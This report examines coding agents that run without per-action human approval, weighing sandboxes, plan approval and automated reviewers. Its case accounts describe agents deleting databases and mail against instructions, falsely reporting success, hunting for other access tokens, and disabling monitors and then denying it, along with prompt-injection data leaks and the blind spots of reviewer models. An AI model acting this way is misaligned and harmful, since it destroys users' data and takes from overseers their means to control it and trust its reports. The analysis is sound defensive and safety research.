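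A fuller record often exists. In Claude's desktop app, the user can open the session behind each scheduled run and see what the agent did. In scripted runs, Claude Code prints nothing until the run ends unless the user asks it to output each message. Reading all 2,520 calls at five seconds each would take three and a half hours, half as long as the run itself. Searching the log for deletions, uploads and files outside the project would be much faster, but it would miss a harmful command hidden inside a script that the agent wrote and ran.

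Agent makers give mixed advice about how closely to watch a running agent. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to think of `/goal` as a background task "you don't need to monitor". OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, which suggests starting a task at a desk and handling its next decision by phone, warns that remote control is "not a reason to skip reviews". Carlini, who used to break into companies' systems to test their security, worries about programmers releasing software they haven't checked themselves. In his experience, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

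## What goes wrong when nobody is approving?

Most recorded accidents are mundane. An agent deletes or overwrites something it shouldn't have while trying to finish the user's task, and often carries on as if nothing had happened. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens to people who skip the prompts. Users can also end up without an approver when they aren't using bypass mode. Two of the best-known accidents happened to people who had typed instructions telling the agent to wait for permission.

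### Four reasons an agent does harm

In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake, an attacker may have redirected it through prompt injection, or it may be misaligned, by which Anthropic means that it pursues a goal of its own.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other access tokens instead of asking for help. Those tokens might have belonged to different work. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

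An honest mistake comes from a wrong belief about what an action will affect. In one report from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. A shell reads a bare `~` as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. It can be hard to tell a mistake from overeagerness. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent may have guessed wrong, but it could also have asked which job the user meant.

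The blog post *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* describes a prompt injection demonstration from January 2026 by the security company PromptArmor. Hidden text in an ordinary-looking document led Claude to upload sensitive files to an attacker's account. The demonstration had no victim. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and has predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after years of flying with a known fault.

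Anthropic points out that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. But the cause affects how much a user can learn from experience. Accidents happen more or less at random, so a long safe record is some evidence that they are rare. An attacker chooses targets and may leave no visible damage, so someone with an apparently clean record may already be a victim. A misaligned model might behave well for as long as it expected misbehaviour to be caught.

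### What 290 reports of damaged files contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the first systematic study of the damage agents do to users' files, covers 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. It excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They involve 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

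Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had any effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44% of those that recorded the relevant detail, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control usually can't help. The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that made the outcome clear, and easy to undo in only 31%.

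Agents often gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* describes a separate case in which developer James McAulay asked Anthropic's Cowork agent to organise a folder and keep the user data. The agent deleted about 11 gigabytes and marked "Delete user data folder" as a completed task.

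The researchers then assigned causes to all 290 reports. A report could have several, so the counts overlap.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |
| The harness's protections failed or had a way round them | 147 |
| The harness's fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
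| The user had let the harness approve everything | 80 |
| The prompt didn't reveal what the action would do | 31 |

Prompt injection looks rare in this table, but victims are less likely to report it. In 8% of the reports that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, the user never found out. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved stolen access keys.

The harness approved everything in 80 of the 290 reports (28%). That is close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but the similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is no riskier than answering prompts. The reports cover 13 harnesses, while the session figure covers only Claude Code, and 132 of the reports describe attacks or flaws instead of accidents. Someone reporting a deleted folder may also not mention which mode they were using. A fair comparison would need the number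 of actions that ran in each mode.

In the study's example of an uninformative permission prompt, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt shows a chained script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and then searches for the result. The user can also tell Codex to stop asking about the editing command, `sed -i`, which can alter any text file.

The other 185 reports don't list the user's review as a cause. In many of them, the harness didn't require approval for the action. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write anywhere in the project folder without asking, and agents have overwritten files of access keys and discarded unsaved work there. In 77 reports, a shell command could bypass a restriction on the harness's own file tools. For example, an agent that can't open a forbidden file with the built-in reader may be able to print it with `cat`.

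Strict rules can also lead to accidents, because they give users a reason to turn protections off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Three accidents and what the users had approved

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the deletion happened during a freeze on changes.

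Lemkin had imposed the freeze through typed instructions. One was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware, and SaaStr says it gave eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr describes no permission prompt between the agent and the database, and says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. So nobody had switched the prompts off or approved the deletion, and the requirement for permission existed only as text that the model could fail to follow. The agent could reach the live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

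The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back. In later accounts the agent "panicked", but a model can generate an explanation like that for any mistake, so it is poor evidence of what led to the command. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate the two databases and keep the agent out of the live one by default. Those changes would have prevented this loss without any approval.

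The second accident happened to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a "nuclear option" command to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep. Yue sent messages asking what it was doing, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox, while TechBriefly's headline puts the loss at 200 emails.

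Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same problem in 28 of its reports. A better model wouldn't fix this, because no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but testing the agent for weeks on a smaller inbox was a more sensible precaution than that suggests. The small inbox probably never triggered compaction, so the test couldn't reveal the fault. Here too, no prompt appeared before the deletions. Yan opens the study of everyday errands with this case to show that a typed instruction isn't an enforced boundary. The case is also a problem for the idea that users can monitor agents instead of approving their actions, because Yue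 noticed the trouble while it was happening and still couldn't stop it from where she was.

The developer Mike Wolak had permission prompts on. In October 2025, according to the security company Adversa AI, Claude Code ran a command on his computer that deleted files starting from the root folder, which contains everything else. The command failed thousands of times on protected system folders but removed every file that belonged to him, including weeks or months of project work. Adversa AI says Wolak approved the command and that the permission system hadn't detected how destructive it would become. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* adds that the log recorded the command's output but not the command itself, so the log can't show whether Wolak was asked to approve something that looked harmless or an obvious instruction to delete everything.

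Reports of accidents in bypass mode are easy to find, but they are less detailed. The same blog post describes a Reddit user who asked Claude Code in December 2025 to clean up the packages in an old project. The agent's command deleted three project folders and then, because it ended in `~/`, the user's home folder. A prompt would have displayed the command, but the user would still have had to notice those two characters at the end of a line. The post also describes how Kyle Redelinghuys ran Claude Code in bypass mode for nine hours. It built the financial analysis system he wanted, but overwrote a settings file with blank values and tried to change system files unrelated to the project.

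Retellings like these need some caution. The post claims that another deletion happened because the shell replaced the asterisk in `rm -rf *` with a list of names that included a folder called `~`, then read that name as the home folder. Bash expands tildes before asterisks, so the command as described would have deleted everything visible in the folder where it ran, including the `~` folder, but not the home folder.

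Some experienced programmers have reported serious damage too. Steve Yegge gave an agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it wiped a production database password and locked his network (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yegge calls it "dangerous and stupid" to run agents with permission checks disabled. Attackers have also targeted coding agents through compromised software packages, and running an agent without prompts removes one obstacle to such attacks.

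### How often does it happen?

Skeptik Log's *Claude Code without brakes* (2026) states that 32% of developers who use bypass mode have had unintended changes to their files and that 9% have lost data. The post names no survey, sample size or link for either number, so neither should count as evidence. It says its analysis draws on Anthropic's documentation, published benchmarks and developer reports, but neither number appears in Anthropic's two main posts about auto mode. It also says that the incidents in Anthropic's internal log happened with bypass mode on, which Anthropic's post doesn't say.

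A real survey with the same results would still need a comparison group, because people who approve every edit also get changes they didn't want. The 32% would mean little if the figure for manual mode were 30%.

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from public reports, because the share of accidents that people report is unknown. Suppose coding agents had five million users during the period that the 290 reports cover. (The study's only figure is that they had reached millions.) If the 158 confirmed incidents were one in ten of all accidents, there were 1,580, or about one for every 3,200 users. If they were one in 10,000, there were 1.58 million, or nearly one for every three users. Both are conceivable, since someone who loses a home folder may well report it, but someone who restores an overwritten file in a minute probably won't.

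Companies that make harnesses could provide better data, since they can see what their agents attempt, but the figures published so far are limited. Anthropic's March test set of real overeager actions contained only 52 examples, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. This suggests that such attempts are uncommon in its employees' sessions, but the set leaves out whatever nobody noticed, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it came from. The later figure of 6.3% for serious unrequested harm under manual approval covers only flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions is presumably much lower.

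Anthropic reports that auto mode's automated reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions after mid-May at Gusto, a payroll company. Some of those blocks may have prevented damage, but in Anthropic's March tests the reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶), so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

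### If the model has aims of its own

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote of models that pursue goals of their own, "We don't currently see this in practice", and said it evaluates every model it releases for this. That is useful evidence about models up to that point, but a misaligned model would have a reason to hide its goals, so not seeing one is weaker evidence than not seeing accidents would be.

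OpenAI's disclosures in October were harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two of the company's agents weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed it.

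Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

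The innocent explanation is plausible, because each agent could have done what it did by reading one of its instructions too literally. The false denial is harder to explain this way, although agents also give false reports about ordinary bugs, where they have nothing obvious to gain.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, would object to treating overeagerness as an innocent alternative to misalignment. Commenting on an earlier disclosure by OpenAI, he argued that a model that gets around its restrictions to complete a task, when the user obviously wouldn't want that, is the most classic alignment failure. By that standard, Anthropic's agent that went looking for other access tokens was misaligned, though not by Anthropic's standard, because it was still working on the user's task. For a user, an agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal is dangerous whatever its motive.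 Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

People who worry about unsupervised personal machines point out that OpenAI at least had monitoring, even if it could be weakened, and staff who could notice a problem. A home user has no security team, so a misaligned agent could use the owner's saved keys and logins for a long time without anyone knowing. The same model also runs on many computers. Accidents on different machines are mostly unrelated, but a model with a harmful aim could pursue it on all of them, and an unattended run in bypass mode would be a good opportunity.

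Human approvers might matter most in this scenario as witnesses. Suppose a model attempted something harmful on 10,000 machines and users stopped 10% of the attempts, roughly the share estimated earlier for mid-2026. The other 9,000 attempts would succeed, so the prompts would directly protect few people. But a thousand people would have seen the attempt and refused it, and some of them would probably complain in public. If all 10,000 machines ran unattended in bypass mode, there might be no witnesses until the damage appeared. There would also be far fewer witnesses if the model hid the harmful step inside a script, because the prompt would show only a routine command.

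Sceptics can reply that individual users should worry about losing their files and leave worrying about misaligned models to AI companies. Nobody has documented a model pursuing its own aims on a hobbyist's laptop, and the most worrying incidents have happened at AI companies. ABC News reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative earlier in 2026. A company's internal agents may also be able to reach far more valuable systems than a home user's can. And a model able to deceive its maker's monitors would have little trouble deceiving a tired user, given that Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

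The sceptics' case seems stronger for today's models than for future ones, since users who get used to skipping prompts will probably keep doing so when more capable models arrive. The sceptics' best point is that individuals have some protection besides their own oversight. Most use models that run on the maker's servers, so the maker can examine what the agent is doing even when the user isn't looking. Anthropic's safety systems flag some Claude Code sessions for review, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who connect their own programs to its models, describes a system that can stop a conversation.

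That protection has gaps. The system doesn't cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, and for some other requests it can send an alert but doesn't stop the agent. It also runs alongside the agent, so OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the system identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. People who run downloaded models on their own hardware don't have this protection, since the model's maker never sees what the agent does.

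## What can replace a prompt for every action?

A sandbox can remove most permission prompts, because an agent that can't reach the user's other files or unknown internet addresses needs less supervision. Sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Users can also approve a plan instead of each step, answer prompts that describe what an action will do instead of showing the command, and undo mistakes. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people, and each leaves gaps.

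### Limits on files and addresses

With a permission prompt, the user has to predict what a command will do, whereas a sandbox lets the command run and the operating system blocks any action outside the set limits. If `npm test` runs code that tries to delete photographs outside those limits, the deletion fails even if nobody has read the code.

Anthropic describes how Claude Code's sandbox handles a shell command:

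1. Claude Code starts the command inside a boundary that macOS or Linux enforces. Any program that the command starts is inside the boundary too.
2. The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even there, it can't change Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions.
3. It can read almost everything on the computer, including saved access keys, unless the user forbids this.
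4. It has no direct route to the internet. Its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against the user's list. The list starts empty, and in manual mode a new address produces a prompt.
5. In the sandbox's auto-allow setting, a command that stays inside the boundary usually runs without a prompt.

The limits on files and network addresses depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

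Anthropic gives no sample or time period for the 84% reduction in prompts. If the reduction held at Kiro's rate of prompting, a 200-call task would produce about five prompts instead of 32. Users would then have time for more informative prompts, since answering five of the most informative kind that Hossain tested would take under three minutes. But a seven-hour overnight run would still produce about 64 prompts, so users couldn't leave an agent unattended overnight in a sandbox that still prompts for exceptions.

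The 84% also measures interruptions, not accidents. A test that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026 is a better argument for a boundary. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing about it looked like an attack, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and which addresses it could reach would have stopped it. Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read those keys, so only the address limit could have kept them from being sent out.

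### Why the network is the harder part

Willison says controlling file access is easy but controlling network access is "really hard". A rule about an address is broader than a rule about a folder because it covers everything the service at that address can do.

Anthropic learned this from an attack on Cowork, its agent for office work, which needs access to Anthropic's servers to function. Someone showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for those servers. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic now has a proxy that rejects any key other than the one it issued for that session.

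An individual can't easily build something like that for every site. Programmers need GitHub, for instance, but an attacker with a GitHub account can use it too. The standard proxy also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It relies on the address the program gives, so a malicious program may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden server as one to a permitted server.

The same proxy blocks some legitimate work. Most database programs try to connect directly instead of through the proxy, so their connections fail even when the user has approved the address.

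### Keeping a sandbox working

Unlike Codex's sandbox, Claude Code's is off until the user runs `/sandbox`. On Windows it works only inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows. Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox, and on a Mac neither do git commands that connect over SSH. The usual fix for Docker is to exclude it from the sandbox, which gives Docker commands the user's full access again.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports, lists a badly fitting sandbox as a cause in 41. Sandboxes had blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Mac users also have a longer-term worry because, as Willison points out, Claude Code and Codex both rely on an Apple tool that Apple has marked as deprecated since at least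 2017.

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt unless an old allow rule matches the command and approves the retry silently. In bypass mode, the retry runs without a prompt, and commands can also reach addresses that aren't on the user's list. A user who turns on the sandbox and then skips permissions therefore has much less protection than they might think. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` stops the retries, and `strictAllowlist: true` blocks unlisted addresses. Without a third setting, `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start.

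### A separate machine

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, its plugins' helper programs and the scripts it runs automatically are outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says the sandbox isn't enough for unattended runs, and recommends putting all of Claude Code inside a boundary.

A user can limit the entire program with Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a container. Schmidt (2026), in *How to Run Claude Code in YOLO Mode Without Losing Your Credentials*, counted more than a hundred approvals in one afternoon and recommends a container that leaves access keys on the main computer, out of the agent's reach. Anthropic rates the setup effort as medium for a container and high for a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

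Running a virtual machine smoothly is hard even for a company. Cowork originally ran entirely inside one, and whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole app was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent outside so that it could help the user fix the problem, and only the code that the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine.

Cloud sessions avoid the set-up because the agent works on the company's machine. In Anthropic's version, the user's GitHub key stays outside the session. The agent gets a limited substitute, and a proxy checks, for example, that the agent publishes only to the agreed branch of the project. Willison prefers to use someone else's computer because the worst outcome is a break-in on a machine that isn't yours, though he adds that the source code can still leak.

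### Approving a plan

Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people who click through prompts still pay attention to plans.

Plans may get more attention because they arrive before the work starts, are usually in ordinary language, and are easy to send back while the agent hasn't built anything yet. The figures don't show which of these reasons matters, and people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. The gap is also per decision, not per task. At Kiro's rate, someone who refuses 3% of prompts turns down about one command in a 200-call task, more than the 0.39 refusals expected from one plan at a 39% refusal rate.

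None of this shows that approving plans prevents harm, since users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan to "remove the old test files" may be sensible, but a later command could delete files from the wrong folder. A prompt injection can also arrive after the approval, in a file the agent opens while carrying out the plan. And approving a plan doesn't make the harness enforce it.

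To measure how well plan approval protects users, researchers would have to put harmful steps into some plans and count how many users object. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, plan approval is best seen as a good way to get the right software built, with an unknown safety benefit.

### Prompts that state the effect

The best evidence from people is still Hossain's experiment, in which volunteers stopped more harmful requests when the prompt told them more.

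In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined a different weakness: the agent often writes the description the user reads. They had a separate program build the prompt from the action itself. No people took part in the study, and the approvers were either language models or simple simulations of a person.

In one case, the user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to another address. Fifteen language models all approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw an independent prompt that listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the independent prompt. With the independent prompt, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none, mostly because the test used placeholder text in place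 of real messages. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%.

The simulated people are more useful as a warning. When the simulated approver trusted whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either prompt, because the better prompt still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5%. It is unknown whether real users rely on the descriptions in Claude Code's prompts in the same way. The simulations also suggest that limiting the number of requests helps only partly, since an agent that kept asking still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

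A prompt can accurately describe an action as `npm test` without showing what the command will do, so something has to watch it run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a system that sits between the agent and the disk. The command starts without a prompt. If code hidden in it tries to open the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user whether to allow the read. The user can answer just for that read or set a rule for the file, which then applies to any command that tries to read it.

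On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 0.4 for Codex. A script approved every prompt, so the test counted interruptions but couldn't show whether people would make better decisions.

### Undoing mistakes

If users could reverse every mistake, they would need few prompts. Git lets them do this for part of a project. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude edit files in the project without checking each edit, partly because the user can review the edits through version control. But Git tracks only the files the user has told it to track, which often leaves out settings, keys and large files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

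YoloFS tries to cover these gaps by holding back every change to the original files until the user accepts it. After each command, the system saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a code-checking tool deleted source files. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three it accepted the changes. For example, an installation script overwrote the project's settings, and Claude judged this normal. A user could still have rejected those changes, but no users took part, so there is no evidence that one would have. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a person reviewing thousands of changed lines after an agent has run overnight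 could easily miss a rewritten settings file.

YoloFS is open source but runs only on Linux. Undo cannot make a password secret again after an agent has sent it to someone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before it lets a command read sensitive files.

### Does every product force the same choice?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen products let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 let users write rules. They argue that no existing approach gives strong protection for little effort. Approving each action protects well but wears people out. Boundaries take less effort but tend to widen with each "always allow", and only two products offered a way to narrow them. Formal rules protect well, but ordinary users can't write them.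 Yan's study of errands gives a reason for caution about simpler rules, since people with standing rules stopped less overreach than people who approved every action.

The review's ratings on this scale are judgements, and its rating for approval seems too generous. Approval protects well only if people use the chance to refuse, and Anthropic's paid testers rarely did. The review also says that users click through more than 90% of browser security warnings, but Akhawe and Felt measured rates well below that in both browsers.

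Wang and colleagues considered one alternative promising: risk-adaptive screening, their term for running harmless actions automatically and sending risky ones to the user. They wrote that it had "zero production adoption", but that is no longer true. Kiro's "Approve for me" fits the description closely, since it passes doubtful actions to the user. Claude Code's auto mode is a looser fit, because it usually blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March, before the review's cut-off, and to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

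One of the review's five arguments for keeping people involved was that 21 products had independently settled on human approval. Companies have since moved the other way, which weakens that argument. The argument that a model can't know what the user never told it is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what companies sell.

### What one person with one laptop can do

Someone who stays at the keyboard can turn on the built-in sandbox in a few minutes on a Mac. The settings that stop unsandboxed retries and prevent commands from reading personal folders are worth adding. For an unattended run, a cloud session is easiest if the project is already on GitHub, and a container suits work that has to stay on the laptop. Before either kind of run, the user can save a version in git, make a backup on an external drive, and unplug the drive.

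| Measure | Effort for one person | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Minutes on a Mac, more on Linux or Windows | Files in the project, approved addresses, tools other than the shell |
| Container | Medium, plus upkeep | The project folder and any keys placed inside, approved addresses |
| Cloud session | Almost none, with a subscription | The project's code, and whatever the agent publishes |
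| Plan approval | One decision per task | Every command that departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Git and an unplugged backup | A few minutes each time | Leaked secrets, sent messages, work done since the backup |

Online accounts are the biggest gap in what a sandbox protects. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, a sandbox on her computer would not have stopped it, because the agent was supposed to have access to the mail service. A connection that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions, and it needs no upkeep if the service offers one. A prompt is still useful for irreversible actions that an agent must be able to take, such as sending money, provided prompts are rare enough that the user reads them.

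## Is a second model a better approver than the user?

A second model is almost certainly a better approver than a user who approves prompts out of habit. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the paid testers refused 13.6%. But the reviewer does much worse when the user's request is vague or when a command's text doesn't reveal what it will do. In an independent test built from vague requests, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Someone who reads every prompt carefully could lose protection by switching to auto mode.

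### How auto mode reaches a decision

When the agent requests an action in auto mode, Claude Code works through a fixed order, which Anthropic documents:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. A few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
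3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to the reviewer. The first check is fast and produces only a yes or a no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first check comes out as a block, the same model gets the same material again and reasons about it before answering. The second answer counts.
5. If that is also a block, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. A scripted run has nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

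The reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and any standing instructions the user has written for the project. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also withholds command results and file contents because a prompt injection would arrive through them. A separate check scans those results and files before the agent reads them and adds a warning if anything looks like an attack.

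Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, it can't always tell what a request is based on. If the agent asks to delete a job by its number, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the explanations and results, it became worse at spotting overreach. When it was given only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

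The reviewer treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also enforces limits the user types, such as "don't push". But only a deny rule is sure to last, because the reviewer reads typed limits from the conversation each time and can lose one when the harness compresses a long session, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her email.

### Codex and Kiro

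Amazon and OpenAI have made different choices, which Giri and Raina describe for Kiro and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes for Codex.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions that no rule covers, except reading and editing in the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no rule covers |
| What the reviewer can decide | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
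| When repeated blocks end the arrangement | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn stops | 3 steps in a row, then prompts |
| Reviewer's model | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking (April 2026) | An Anthropic model |

OpenAI gives its reviewer some information that Anthropic withholds from its own, including command results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. It can therefore find out what a job number refers to, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test that included both reviewers, but each ran with its own company's agent, so the results can't show which reviewer design is better.

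Codex also depends less on its reviewer. In the snapshot from inside OpenAI, the sandbox handled 9,280 of 10,000 actions, and the reviewer denied seven of the other 720. The reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so it can't stop the agent from deleting the project's own files.

According to Giri and Raina, Kiro's rules settled about 70% of actions in a week of use by Amazon's staff, and the reviewer examined the rest. It passed 2% of those to the user, or about six prompts for every 1,000 actions, compared with 158 under Kiro's manual approval. The drop is large, although the two figures come from different samples.

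Yan's experiment suggests that blocking a doubtful action is safer than asking the user about it. The screening model flagged all seven cases of overreach, along with three of the 11 actions the tasks required. People then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all of the overreach, but also the three useful actions. Giri and Raina published no figure for how many harmful actions Kiro's reviewer catches, so it's unknown how often its flags are correct.

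### Anthropic's tests in March

Anthropic ran the first tests itself and published results for the fast check alone and for both checks together.

| Test set | What it measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

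The second check cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. With the fast check alone, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions. With both checks, a seven-hour overnight run of 2,520 calls would have about ten needless blocks, half the limit. But the second check also let through 39 more of the 1,000 data leaks and more than doubled the share of overreach missed.

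The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might well find harder to spot too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite work already in the online repository. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

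OpenAI's reviewer did better on OpenAI's own tests, denying 90.3% of synthetic overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code or steal data, as Trębacz and colleagues report. The two products can't be ranked from these numbers, because each company wrote its own test and OpenAI's overreach cases were invented while Anthropic's 52 were real.

### The evidence behind the new default

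When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it added three more comparisons to the experiment with paid testers. Two involved outside companies.

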